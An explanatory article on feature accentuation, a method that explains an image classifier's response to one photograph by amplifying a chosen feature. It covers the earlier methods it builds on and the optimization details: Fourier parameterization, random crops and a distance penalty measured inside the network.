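# Feature accentuation: explaining a network's response to one image by amplifying what it responds to

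## What do heatmaps and feature visualizations each leave unexplained?

Feature accentuation is a technique for explaining why an image-processing neural network responds as it does to a particular picture. It changes the picture in small steps so that a chosen part of the network responds more strongly, while a penalty keeps the result close to the original. Whatever becomes more prominent may be what the network was responding to in the original picture. Hamblin, Fel and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Feature Accentuation* to fill a gap between two older tools, attribution maps, which are heatmaps of the regions that influenced a response, and feature visualization, which synthesizes an image that makes part of a network respond strongly.

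### What a classifier computes

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each class in a fixed list. Most classifiers in this literature were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), an early paper on both heatmaps and feature visualizations, used a version with 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it combines its inputs, until the right class tends to get the highest score. Nobody specifies which visual properties should separate an iguana from a terrapin, so nobody knows in advance which ones the trained network uses.

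An image network computes its scores from the pixels through a series of layers. Each layer uses the previous layer's output to compute new numbers, called activations. In a convolutional network, a layer applies the same set of detectors at every position in the image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) pictures a layer's activations as a cube, with two axes for the position in the image and the third for the detector. One cell of the cube is a unit, or neuron, and one detector across all positions is a channel.

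Detectors in early layers respond to simple things like edges, and those in deeper layers respond to more complex patterns. Zeiler and Fergus showed this in 2014 for the network AlexNet. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts their work among the first modern efforts of this kind. InceptionV1, the classifier that Hamblin and colleagues used for most of their work, follows the same pattern. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of units in one of InceptionV1's early layers that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, and a later unit that responds to dog heads in any pose.

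A classifier's raw class scores are called logits. The softmax function usually turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results, so the probability of one class depends on the logits of all the others. If three classes have logits 5, 4 and 0, the first has a probability of about 73%. If the second logit drops from 4 to 0, the probability of the first class rises to about 99%, although its own logit has not changed. The logit is therefore the better target when looking for evidence in favor of a class. Simonyan and colleagues tried both and got poor pictures from the probabilities. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) report much the same in *Feature Visualization*, though they allow that the softmax may just be harder to optimize through.

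Single units are not always the best thing to ask about. Unit 55 in the InceptionV1 layer mixed4e responds to cat faces, to the fronts of cars and to cat legs, and Olah, Cammarata and colleagues found no subtle property common to the three that would account for it. Researchers therefore use a more general notion. Write all the activations of layer ℓ for an image x as one long vector, f_ℓ(x). A feature is a vector v of the same length, that is, a direction in the space of possible activations, and the response of the feature to the image is the dot product

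f_v(x) = f_ℓ(x) · v

which means: multiply each activation by the matching entry of v and add up the products. If v has a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else, the response is just the activation of one unit. With a 1 at every position of one channel, it is the total activation of that channel. And if ℓ is the layer of class scores, a single 1 picks out one logit. Other choices of v mix units. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert added a "black and white" unit to a "mosaic" unit and got a black-and-white version of the mosaic. They also found that random directions often have a recognizable meaning, though less often than single units do.

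### One picture per feature, one heatmap per image

Heatmaps and feature visualizations both rely on the network being differentiable, which makes it possible to compute how much a response would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. This list of sensitivities is the gradient. Gradient ascent on an image repeatedly moves every pixel a small distance in the direction that raises the response. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the update rule as x ← x + η ∂f(x)/∂x, where x is the image, f is the response and η is the step size. Unlike in training, the weights stay fixed and only the image changes.

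Feature visualization runs gradient ascent from a starting point that contains no picture. Simonyan and colleagues began with an all-zero image and maximized a class logit minus a penalty on large pixel values, which produced an artificial image of what raises the score for, say, a given breed of dog. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert began with random noise and maximized the responses of hidden units and channels as well as logits. Without constraints, the procedure produces fine-grained noise that excites the network strongly but is almost unrecognizable to people, so much of the work goes into constraints that push the image towards something natural. The optimization links the image's content causally to the response. Photographs that excite a unit may share properties that have nothing to do with the response, whereas everything in a synthesized image is there because it raised the response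 or because the constraints favored it.

Attribution starts from an existing image and does not change it. The method of Simonyan and colleagues is the easiest to follow. If a class score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would give the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from a weighted sum, but a weighted sum can approximate it near any given image, and the weights of that approximation are the gradient of the score at that image. The heatmap shows the largest absolute gradient among each pixel's color channels, and it takes a single backward pass through the network. A bright pixel is one where a small change would alter the score a lot. Later methods work differently (Grad-CAM, for example, builds a coarser map from the activations and gradients of an intermediate layer), but they also produce a map of regions laid over the photograph.

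The two tools also differ in scope. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, illustrate the usual distinction between local and global explanations with a medical example. A local explanation is about why a model gave one patient a particular diagnosis, while a global one is about why it generally gives that diagnosis to a whole group of patients. Attribution is local because each image gets its own heatmap. Feature visualization is global because each feature gets one picture, or a handful, that stays the same whichever image is being explained.

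### The iguana

Hamblin and colleagues show the gap between heatmaps and feature visualizations with a photograph of an iguana. InceptionV1 responds to it with high logits for several classes, and the heatmaps for those classes mark similar regions. Suppose one of the classes is "terrapin". A bright patch over the animal's head would fit the idea that the terrapin logit responds to scaly skin, but it would fit just as well if the logit responded to the outline of the head, the color or the eye.

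Rudin (2018) had made the same point with a starker example in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. For one photograph of a dog, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. She argues that heatmaps tend to follow edges, which are the same for every class. She also objects to showing only the heatmap for the correct class, because a reader who never sees the flute map will take the husky map for an explanation. The complaint that heatmaps give the "where" without the "what" has since become common. It motivates *CRAFT* (2022), in which Fel (also an author of *Feature Accentuation*) and colleagues add extracted concepts to the heatmap, and it appears again in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025).

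Feature visualization shows what the network responds to. For each class that the iguana photograph activates, one can synthesize an exemplar, an image that drives that class's logit very high. But the exemplar has no visible connection to the iguana. It may be full of shells and flippers, for example, which do not appear in the photograph.

Hidden units have the same problem. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe a unit whose single synthesized image showed eyes and downward curves, as though the unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads. When they optimized several images together, with an extra term that pushed the images to differ, some had no eyes, but all had the texture of fur. One photograph that excites the unit shows a spoon, whose texture and color are similar enough to dog fur to excite it. The first synthesized image would have done little to explain that response. Experiments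 have also raised doubts about whether a network processes synthesized images the way it processes photographs.

Combining heatmaps with feature visualizations explains more than a heatmap alone, but it still doesn't show what in a particular image a feature responded to. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* pairs each active unit with its feature visualization and adds heatmaps, so for a photograph of a Labrador retriever, a user can see that a floppy-ear detector is active, where it is active, and how much it contributes to the classification. But the detector's visualization is the same for every dog. InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear detectors, which appear to differ in the droopiness and length of the ear and in what surrounds it, and a fixed visualization cannot show which of these properties the ear in this photograph has.

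Image-seeded optimization runs the same gradient ascent as feature visualization but starts from the photograph instead of noise. If the terrapin logit responds to the iguana's skin, then changing the photograph to raise that logit should alter the skin, and the direction of the change (more like a shell, perhaps, or more wrinkled) should indicate what the logit was responding to. The altered photograph thus adds the content missing from a heatmap while keeping the context missing from a feature visualization. The idea is older than feature accentuation and goes back at least to DeepDream and the caricatures that followed it. Without constraints, the optimization covers the whole image with invented detail, but if the constraints are too strong, the changes are too small to see. Hamblin and colleagues claim that their combination of methods produces visible, local and natural-looking changes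 without using a second model.

### Why single images matter in practice

Global explanations are enough for someone who wants to know what a network has learned overall. People need local explanations mostly to understand errors. Hamblin and colleagues note that attribution is used far more than feature visualization, and they say this is because it explains the model's response to particular images, such as one it has misclassified.

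In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested whether heatmaps help reveal a model's errors. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on chest X-rays from one American hospital, and evaluated both there, at a second American hospital and on X-rays from Hanoi. Depending on the model and the site, between 47% and 66% of positive calls were false. The convolutional network's heatmaps concentrated on the chest at every site, for correct and wrong calls alike, so they did not help doctors spot errors by showing that the model's evidence lay in the wrong place.

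The researchers then tested how well this concentration separates correct calls from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the convolutional network at the training hospital, the concentration scored 0.484, while the distance between the model's own score and its decision threshold scored 0.646. On the Hanoi images the concentration carried some information (0.618), but its relation to correctness was the reverse of that at the training hospital, so a rule fitted at that hospital gave it the wrong sign. Adding the concentration to an error detector calibrated at the training hospital never raised the detector's score by more than 0.011. The measure is coarse, since it records only whether the heat falls on the chest. But a doctor who glances at a heatmap makes much the same check, and a network that mistakes a harmless shadow in the lung for a lesion will pass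 it.

Chapagai and colleagues asked whether a heatmap can reveal that a prediction is wrong. A developer often knows this already, because the image has a label, and wants to know why, which heatmaps also struggle to explain. *RISE*, a paper on a heatmap method that needs no access to a network's internals, shows a photograph of a black sheep that a ResNet50 classifier confuses with a cow (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). The heatmap locates the evidence on the animal, but it doesn't separate the effect of the sheep's color from that of its shape. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data had too few black sheep, which is a reasonable conjecture but not something the heatmap shows.

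The cause of an error may also lie outside the animal. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) includes a jay that a classifier mistook for a little blue heron. A textual explanation named the wetland habitat, which is the likely cause because most training photographs of that heron show it in wetlands. A developer who knows what the classifier responded to can tell which photographs to add to the training set.

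Hamblin and colleagues apply accentuation to errors of this sort by amplifying the wrong class in the misclassified photograph. In one example, InceptionV1 labels a barber shop a truck, and as the truck logit rises, the shop's wrinkled curtain comes to resemble the side of a truck. In another, it labels a picture of archery a chainsaw. The amplified version suggests that the network treated the orange-tipped arrows as the saw's handle and their gray shafts as the blade. A heatmap highlighting the curtain or the arrows would have left people to guess at these resemblances. Accentuation still involves some guessing, because people decide what the changed picture resembles. The claim that the curtain caused the error is a hypothesis, which one could test by covering the curtain and running the classifier again.

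## What happened when earlier methods started from a real image?

Image-seeded optimization became widely known in June 2015 through pictures from Google in which clouds had turned into birds and horizons had filled with pagodas. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) made these pictures by passing an ordinary photograph through a classifier, picking one layer, and changing the photograph by gradient ascent to strengthen whatever the layer had already detected. Two weeks later they released code in a second post, *DeepDream* (2015), which gave the technique its name.

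### Amplifying whatever a layer detects

DeepDream has no target class. Its objective, as Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert write it, is the sum of the squared activations of a whole layer. Call the activations a₁, a₂ and so on. The gradient of the sum with respect to the image x is

2 (a₁ ∂a₁/∂x + a₂ ∂a₂/∂x + …)

so each unit pushes the image in the direction that would raise its own activation, with a force proportional to how active it already is. A unit at zero contributes nothing. A unit at 6 counts three times as much as a unit at 2, and after the step it will probably be higher still. This feedback loop is how a cloud that looks slightly like a bird ends up as a detailed bird.

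The result depends on the layer, the training data and the photograph. Mordvintsev and colleagues got strokes and ornament-like patterns from lower layers, and complex patterns or whole objects from higher ones. Their cloud pictures filled with animals because the network had trained mostly on animals. In other photographs, rocks and trees turned into buildings, and birds and insects appeared on leaves.

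In its early iterations, DeepDream reveals something about the photograph. *Deep Convolutional Networks as Models of Generalization and Blending Within Visual Creativity* (2016) reports that patterns grow first in regions that already contain them, so a layer that responds to arcs tends to place them along the curved edge of a person's eye socket. After many iterations, every region contains a strongly activating pattern, even where there was none at first. Nothing in the objective indicates when DeepDream stops amplifying existing patterns and starts inventing new ones. The objective also mixes all the units of a layer, so it can't be used to explain a single feature's response, such as why the terrapin logit responds to an iguana.

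Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, turned the idea into a more controlled method, which they called caricaturization. Write Φ(x) for a layer's activations on the image x, and x₀ for the seed image. Their method starts at x₀ and minimizes

R(x) − (C/Z) ⟨Φ(x), max(0, Φ(x₀))⟩

where the angle brackets stand for the dot product and max(0, Φ(x₀)) is the list of the seed image's activations with the negative ones set to zero. C is a constant that sets the balance between the two terms, and Z is the squared length of max(0, Φ(x₀)), which makes the dot product divided by Z exactly 1 at the start. R(x) penalizes extreme pixel values and abrupt differences between neighboring pixels. The method also shifts the image by a few random pixels at each step, a trick from the Google work that gives crisper results.

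Apart from R and the random shifts, a caricature and a DeepDream start in the same direction if no activation is negative. They diverge after the first step because DeepDream keeps updating each unit's weight as the image changes, whereas a caricature keeps the weights from the seed image. New patterns that appear while a caricature is being optimized therefore gain no extra weight.

Mahendran and Vedaldi used each layer of VGG-M to caricature a photograph of a red fox. VGG-M is a classifier with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, in which every unit takes input from the whole image. The first block of layers only saturated the colors. The second convolutional layer exaggerated long, linear structures, the fourth exaggerated round ones, and the fifth exaggerated the fox's head. The fully connected layers produced mixtures of fox heads, including several in the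 background, where the photograph had none.

So fixed weights did not prevent hallucination, and another of their experiments suggests why. When they reconstructed photographs of a spoonbill and a monkey from the activations of a fully connected layer in a related network, they got several copies of the animal or its parts, at different positions and scales. If a layer's activations hardly depend on where a head is, a second head in the background can raise the objective about as well as a clearer head in the middle. The penalties in R don't discourage the second head either, because they measure only how smooth and moderate the new image is, and no term measures its distance from the seed image.

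### Real images as a source of variety

Other researchers used real images for a different purpose, to get several pictures of one feature. A single logit can respond to very different pictures. A "grocery store" logit, for example, has to respond to both rows of produce and a storefront. But ascent from random noise tends to produce much the same picture each time. Three groups tried to get more varied pictures. The first two used real images to do this, and sometimes started from one in their experiments.

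Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, used photographs to choose which units were on during the ascent, but did not start the ascent from a photograph. A unit in a fully connected layer passes a signal on only if its input is positive, so each image switches some units on and leaves the others off. Wei and colleagues clustered images of one class by their activations, found each cluster's on/off pattern, and imposed that pattern during the ascent, so that the gradient flowed only through the units that were on. The resulting pictures differed in scale, angle and color, among other things.

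They also edited photographs directly, changing only the pixels inside a mask. In one case, the classifier's top prediction for a picture of grassland was "hay", and gradient ascent filled the masked area with hay in several styles. The changes were visible and stayed inside the mask, but they don't explain the prediction. Wei and colleagues point out that the network can predict such a label because certain objects and scenes occur together in its training images. Drawing hay over the grassland doesn't identify what in the original picture raised the score. In another case, they located the head of a Persian cat by finding the pixels with the largest gradients and replaced it with the heads of various Angoras, which removed the evidence that an explanation would have to clarify.

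*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) starts from averages of real images. For each class, the method sorts about 1,300 training images into ten clusters, averages the 15 images nearest the center of each cluster, and starts gradient ascent from that blurry average. For the "bell pepper" logit, starting from one cluster's average produces a single red pepper on a white background, and starting from another's produces green peppers on the plant. The average supplies a color scheme and a rough layout, and the optimization fills in the rest.

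Nguyen and colleagues started from an average of 15 photographs, but they also tried single training images, the kind of image someone might want explained. Sometimes the optimization kept the type of picture and changed the details, as when it completely redrew an ostrich and added at least one more. Sometimes it changed the type, turning a stuffed or cut-open pepper into a whole one. The researchers suggest that whole and stuffed peppers may share so many details that the seed image has too little influence, that the network may never have learned to associate stuffing with peppers, or that whole peppers may be so common in training that the optimization tends to produce them from almost any starting image. The second explanation would be a finding about the network, but the resulting picture can't show which of the three is right.

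In one set of images, the target was the "fishing reel" logit and the seed image showed a fish on grass. The ascent added more fish and no reels. This is closer to an explanation, since it suggests that the network uses fish as evidence for a reel. Nguyen and colleagues called this by-product interesting but did not develop it into a method. They also tried penalizing the distance from the starting image in one of the network's late layers, hoping to stop different starting points from converging on the same picture, but saw no improvement in preliminary experiments. Feature accentuation later used a similar penalty in an early layer.

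Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert judged that starting the optimization from varied images had limited success. They got variety without real images by optimizing several pictures together, as they did for the dog-fur unit, with an extra term that makes the pictures differ. That term can also add unrelated things, such as eyes. The method doesn't explain the response to a particular image, because it doesn't start from one.

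### Too much change, or none that anyone can see

According to Hamblin and colleagues, earlier attempts to explain an image by gradient ascent on an ordinary classifier either filled the picture with invented detail, as in DeepDream, or changed it in ways nobody can see.

A remark by Nguyen and colleagues helps explain the first outcome. Each step of the ascent on an "ostrich" logit both intensifies the ostriches already in the image and draws fragments of new ones. Explaining the seed image requires only the intensified ostriches, but the gradient combines the two changes, with no way to separate them.

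The second outcome follows from the number of pixels. Suppose that a score is simply a weighted sum of the pixel values, w·x, for an image of 224 × 224 pixels with three color channels, which makes n = 150,528 values between 0 and 1. Now add a small change η to the image. The score becomes

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

so it grows by w·η. If no pixel value may move by more than ε, the best choice is to raise every value whose weight is positive by ε and to lower every value whose weight is negative by ε. Each value then adds ε times the size of its weight, and the total gain is ε·m·n, where m is the mean absolute weight. Digital images usually store each value in 256 steps, so the smallest possible change is ε = 1/255. With m = 0.01, the gain is

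150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 5.9

Each value contributes only a tiny amount, and people can't see a shift of one step in 255. But if the score is a logit and the other logits stay the same, a gain of 5.9 multiplies the odds of that class against any other by about 365. If every weight has size 0.01, moving each value up or down by 1/255 at random typically changes the score by only about 0.015, nearly 400 times less than 5.9.

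Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this argument to explain adversarial examples, which are images altered by tiny, deliberately chosen changes that make a classifier fail. The limit ε does not depend on the size of the image, but the gain grows in proportion to n, so an invisible change can always have a big effect if the image is large enough. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a similar result for ordinary straight-line distance. A classifier that decides by the sign of w·x can be made to switch its answer by moving the image slightly more than |w·x| divided by the length of w. In the example above, canceling a score of 5.9 takes a move of about 1.5, which is less than 1% of the length of a uniformly mid-gray image.

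A penalty on pixel distance makes the problem worse, because it favors spreading the change thinly. Suppose again that all the weights have size 0.01, and that the optimization may move a total distance of 1.5. Spreading the change over all 150,528 values gains 5.9. Concentrating it on a patch of 20 × 20 pixels would shift each value there by about 11 steps, which a person might notice, but would gain only about 0.5. An optimizer with a distance penalty will therefore produce the invisible change. The same happens with projected gradient ascent, which *Sensory Optimization* (2019) mentions as a way to keep a DeepDream close to its photograph, if the permitted distance is small. This procedure moves the image back inside that distance after each step, and the thinly spread change still gains the most.

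The prediction also holds for real classifiers, which are not weighted sums. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the pixels of a photograph by an amount that matches the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, in the direction given by the sign of the gradient. This changed how GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1, the network in the iguana example) classified the photograph. It is less certain that linearity is the full reason. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found significant non-linear behavior even over the short distance between an image and its adversarial version, and more of it than in a random direction. The calculation therefore shows that a linear score is enough to make a classifier vulnerable to invisible changes, but it does not establish that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason.

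Making the invisible change large enough to see does not always make it understandable. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it got 1.6% of them wrong. The most effective perturbation of a linear model can be calculated exactly, and a large perturbation of this kind raised the error rate to 99%. The pattern was visible, but they thought a human observer would not readily see that it had anything to do with the difference between a 3 and a 7. Mahendran and Vedaldi also note that adversarial noise can move an image to any desired class. For someone explaining an error, a rise in the truck logit is therefore not evidence that the photograph contained anything that looked like a truck.

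To explain a network's response to one image, an optimization has to make visible changes in the regions the feature responded to, not across the background. It would also help if these changes came from the network under study alone. Adding a second model that has learned what photographs look like can produce realistic pictures, but Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert warn that it may then be unclear what came from the classifier and what came from the other model. Wei and colleagues used a simpler aid, which pulls each patch of the picture towards its nearest match in a database of real patches, but this also brings in content from outside the network. Classifiers trained to resist adversarial changes avoid a second model, but they are not the networks people usually want to explain. Hamblin and colleagues keep the ordinary classifier and change what the optimization treats as a small step.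 They adjust the image's frequencies instead of its pixels, and measure its distance from the seed image inside the network.

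## How does feature accentuation change an image, step by step?

Hamblin and colleagues combine the two aims of feature accentuation, a stronger response and closeness to the seed image, in a single score, and the method changes the image step by step to raise that score. Leaving out some random transformations for the moment, the score of an image x is

f_v(x) − λ ‖f_r(x) − f_r(x₀)‖

Here x₀ is the seed image, f_v(x) is the response of the chosen feature, and f_r(x) is the list of activations in the regularization layer, which normally comes well before the feature's own layer. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squares, so the second term measures how far apart x and x₀ are in the regularization layer. The regularization strength λ sets how heavily that distance is penalized.

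Suppose the terrapin logit is 12 for the iguana photograph. One altered version raises it to 20 at a distance of 5, and a more heavily altered version raises it to 23 at a distance of 20. With λ = 0.1, the photograph scores 12 and the altered versions score 19.5 and 21, so the heavily altered one scores highest. With λ = 1, the scores are 12, 15 and 3, so the lightly altered one scores highest. With λ = 2, they are 12, 10 and −17, so the original photograph does.

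The full objective, Definition 2.1 in *Feature Accentuation*, is to find the z that maximizes

f_v(τ(F⁻¹(z))) − λ ‖f_r(τ(F⁻¹(z))) − f_r(τ(x₀))‖

F is the discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, or stripes of different widths and orientations. Each entry of z is a complex number that records the strength and position of one wave. The inverse transform, F⁻¹, adds the waves to produce an image, so the optimization adjusts waves instead of pixels. At each step, τ applies a new random transformation, here a crop with some added noise.

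The optimization has to start at the photograph x₀, so the first z must be its Fourier transform, z₀ = F(x₀). Hamblin and colleagues print F⁻¹(x₀) instead, which must be a slip, because the first image would then be F⁻¹(F⁻¹(x₀)). That is the photograph rotated by 180 degrees, apart from a possible change of scale.

### The loop

Hamblin and colleagues used the following settings to accentuate 1,751 ImageNet photographs and test whether InceptionV1 processes accentuated images normally. They found that the settings other than λ and the regularization layer work well in general.

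1. Compute the Fourier transform of the seed image and divide each entry by a fixed weight, which is large for broad waves and small for fine ones. The result is the starting z.
2. Multiply z by the weights and apply the inverse transform to get the current image.
3. Choose 16 random crops, with sides between 5% and 99% of the full image's. Cut each one out of both the current image and the seed image, resize it to fit the network, and add light noise (a standard deviation of 0.02, where black is 0 and white is 1).
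4. Run the crops through the network. Record the feature's response to each crop of the current image, and the activations in the regularization layer, mixed3a, for both versions of each crop.
5. For each crop, subtract λ times the distance from the response, then average the 16 results.
6. Compute the gradient of this average with respect to z, and update z using Adam, a standard optimizer, with a learning rate of 0.05.
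7. Return to step 2 until z has changed 100 times. The last image is the accentuation.

Hamblin and colleagues also recommend an opacity mask, made from a heatmap, to hide the regions that had little influence on the feature's response in the seed image.

The layer mixed3a is the fourth of InceptionV1's twelve main layers and follows three plain convolutions, so its units respond to small, simple patterns, not objects. The procedure runs 100 steps with 16 crops each, which takes 1,600 backward passes through the network. This makes it much slower than the simplest heatmap, which takes one pass, but 100 steps is still few for an optimization of this kind. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert ran 2,560 steps for most of the noise-seeded pictures in *Feature Visualization*, also with Adam at a learning rate of 0.05.

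Hamblin and colleagues released their code as Faccent, an open-source library that extends Lucent, a PyTorch library for feature visualization. Lucent already contains the Fourier parameterization, but by default it starts from small random values. Accentuation starts instead from values computed from the seed image.

### Why waves instead of pixels

Gradient ascent on pixels tends to produce fine-grained noise, partly because of the network's structure. Many convolutional layers move their filters across the image in steps of more than one position, and pooling layers merge neighboring positions into one. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert observed that each such operation leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient as it passes back to the image. The gradient for a deep feature passes through many such operations. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which applies feature visualization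 to image-generating diffusion models, still treats high-frequency noise as the central failure that its regularizers must prevent.

Blurring the image after each step would remove the noise, but it would also remove real edges, and with them the sort of detail (scales, fur, wrinkles) that an explanation may need to show. The weighted Fourier parameterization only slows the fine patterns down. Hamblin and colleagues take it from *Feature Visualization* and from *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018), and write the image as

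x = F⁻¹(z ⊙ w)

where w is the list of weights and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

To see the effect, consider one wave, number k. Its strength in the image is c_k = w_k z_k. (Strictly, each wave has two such numbers, the real and the imaginary part, and the argument applies to each.) Let g_k be the gradient of the score with respect to c_k, that is, how much the score would rise if this wave became slightly stronger. Changing z_k by a small amount changes c_k by w_k times as much, so the gradient with respect to z_k is w_k g_k. Plain gradient ascent with step size η therefore gives

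change in z_k = η w_k g_k

change in c_k = w_k · η w_k g_k = η w_k² g_k

The weight enters twice, once when the gradient passes from the image to z and once when the change in z passes back to the image.

Adam removes one of the two factors. It keeps a running average of each entry's gradient and another of the squared gradient, and moves the entry by the learning rate times the first average divided by the square root of the second. Multiplying every gradient of an entry by the same constant changes nothing, because the constant cancels, and w_k is such a constant. An entry whose gradient keeps the same sign moves by about η per step, whatever the size of the gradient. So

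change in z_k ≈ ±η

change in c_k ≈ ±η w_k

Suppose the weights are one divided by the frequency, so that a wave with 100 stripes across the image has 1/100 of the weight of a wave with one stripe. For the same g_k, plain gradient ascent changes the fine wave 10,000 times less than the broad one, and Adam changes it 100 times less. Lucent's "decay power" setting, 1 by default, controls how steeply the weights fall with frequency.

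Such weights suit photographs because the waves in a typical photograph also get weaker roughly in proportion to their frequency. Dividing by w makes the entries of z about equally large at all frequencies, so an Adam step changes each wave by about the same fraction of its usual strength. If Adam is instead applied directly to pixels, its first step moves every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues used this same perturbation to fool GoogLeNet. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert compared the two directions for the same objective and found that the sign direction increases high frequencies while the weighted Fourier direction reduces them.

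Every image that pixels can represent has a corresponding z with the same score, so the weights don't change which image is best. They change the path the optimization takes, and therefore which of many good solutions it reaches in the time it has. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not tell whether the weighting only speeds up the search or also leads it to better solutions, because their images were still improving when they stopped. The question matters less for accentuation, because the loop stops after 100 steps, before slow-changing fine patterns can catch up. A fine pattern can still appear if the gradient consistently pushes toward it, as it might for scaly skin.

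Hamblin and colleagues compared parameterizations by accentuating the same photographs with each one on InceptionV1. The pixel version produced adversarial noise, while the Fourier version produced visible changes that made sense. A stricter variant called MACO, which fixes the strength of every wave and changes only its position, gave slightly noisier pictures with less contrast. The comparison relies on how the images look, but a badly chosen λ does not explain the pixel version's noise, because Hamblin and colleagues tried six values of λ for each version and kept the most natural-looking result. An earlier study of feature visualization, *Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2020), also found that the pictures differed notably depending on whether they were parameterized with pixels, unweighted waves or weighted waves.

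Lucent makes two more conversions between the waves and the picture. The red, green and blue values of a photograph mostly rise and fall together, so Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert measured this correlation in the training images and optimized in a color space without it. The first conversion turns those colors into red, green and blue. The second passes each value y through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−y)), to keep pixel values between 0 and 1. A seed image has to go through both conversions in reverse before the Fourier transform. The inverse of the sigmoid turns a pixel value p into log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 for mid-gray and about 2.2 for p = 0.9. It is infinite for pure white, so very bright and very dark pixels need a slight adjustment first.

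### Random crops and noise

An image can excite a feature strongly but stop doing so after a tiny shift. To avoid such fragile solutions, the optimization can maximize the average response over many slightly transformed copies. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023), which introduced MACO, used only random crops and noise, and accentuation does the same. The MACO crops had an average size of 25% and tended to fall near the center. For accentuation, Hamblin and colleagues place the crops anywhere, since the part of a photograph that matters may be near an edge.

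Crops reduce fine noise because they move and enlarge the image. A checkerboard that lines up with the stride of the network's filters in one crop is shifted and stretched to a different width in the next. Its gradient therefore points in different directions for different crops and partly cancels in the average over 16 crops. Adam's running average further shrinks whatever remains if its sign changes between optimization steps.

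The current image and the seed image get the same crop. If the current image were cropped to the iguana's head and the seed image to its tail, their distance in mixed3a would be large even before the optimization changed a pixel, and the penalty would push the head to look like the tail. With the same crop and the same noise, the distance starts at exactly zero and grows only when the image changes. Hamblin and colleagues say this distinguishes their approach from earlier work.

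Crop size affects the result a lot. A crop with 5% of the side length of a 224-pixel image is 11 pixels wide, and it is enlarged 20 times before it enters the network. At that scale, the optimization edits small details, and the result looks crisper. But the network receives only the enlarged crop, so a whole tiny terrapin appearing there can raise the terrapin logit. When Hamblin and colleagues allowed only small crops, miniature hallucinations appeared all over the picture. Leaving the small crops out gave less definition. They recommend using the full range of crop sizes at each step, so that a detail has to raise the response both close up and when the crop covers most of the photograph.

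Amplifying a single unit requires different crop sizes. For a human experiment, Hamblin and colleagues amplified one unit at one position in the layer mixed4e and set the minimum crop size to 60%. Such a unit responds to only part of the input image, so a small crop could easily move a different part of the photograph into that area.

Fel and colleagues tested the effect of crops and noise on pictures made from noise for the vision transformer FlexiViT. Leaving out the crops raised the average logit from 5.05 to 8.18, but it also raised the FID, a standard measure of distance from natural photographs, from 208 to 299. Leaving out the noise too raised the logit to 11.7 and the FID to 325. Maximizing the response and keeping the picture natural are thus different goals. Accentuation only has to show what raises the response, so a natural picture is more useful than the highest possible response.

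The noise seems to be optional when there is a distance penalty. Hamblin and colleagues report that accentuation works well without it, and that adding some tends to concentrate the changes in fewer areas. With a lot of noise, the penalty dominates and the image doesn't visibly change. For the weighted-sum classifier described earlier, light noise would do little to prevent adversarial changes, because it doesn't alter the gradient. Any effect noise has in a real network must therefore come from the network's non-linearity.

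### Measuring distance inside the network

Earlier methods for changing a photograph often penalized the distance between pixel values, which doesn't capture patterns. Hamblin and colleagues illustrate this with three gray images: one uniformly a little darker, one uniformly a little lighter, and one with stripes that alternate between the two shades.

Give each image 100 pixels, with shades of 0.50 and 0.52 and stripes one pixel wide. The two flat images differ by 0.02 at every pixel, so the distance between them is

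√(100 × 0.02²) = 0.20

The striped image matches either flat image at half of the pixels and differs by 0.02 at the other half, so its distance from each is

√(50 × 0.02²) ≈ 0.14

The striped image lies between the two flat ones when measured in pixels, but it looks the most different to a person, because its stripes are visible and the flat images are nearly impossible to tell apart.

A simple edge filter subtracts each pixel from its neighbor on the right. It outputs 0 everywhere on both flat images, so the distance between their outputs is 0. On the striped image it outputs 0.02 or −0.02 at every position, so the distance from either flat image is about 0.20 (ignoring the border). The early layers of image networks contain many such filters, and Hamblin and colleagues found that the striped image is far from both flat images in those layers.

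An optimization that penalizes distance in pixels can therefore add faint patterns everywhere with little penalty, even though the network responds to them. The penalty for the same patterns is large when distance is measured in mixed3a. A gradual change in brightness adds little penalty in either case.

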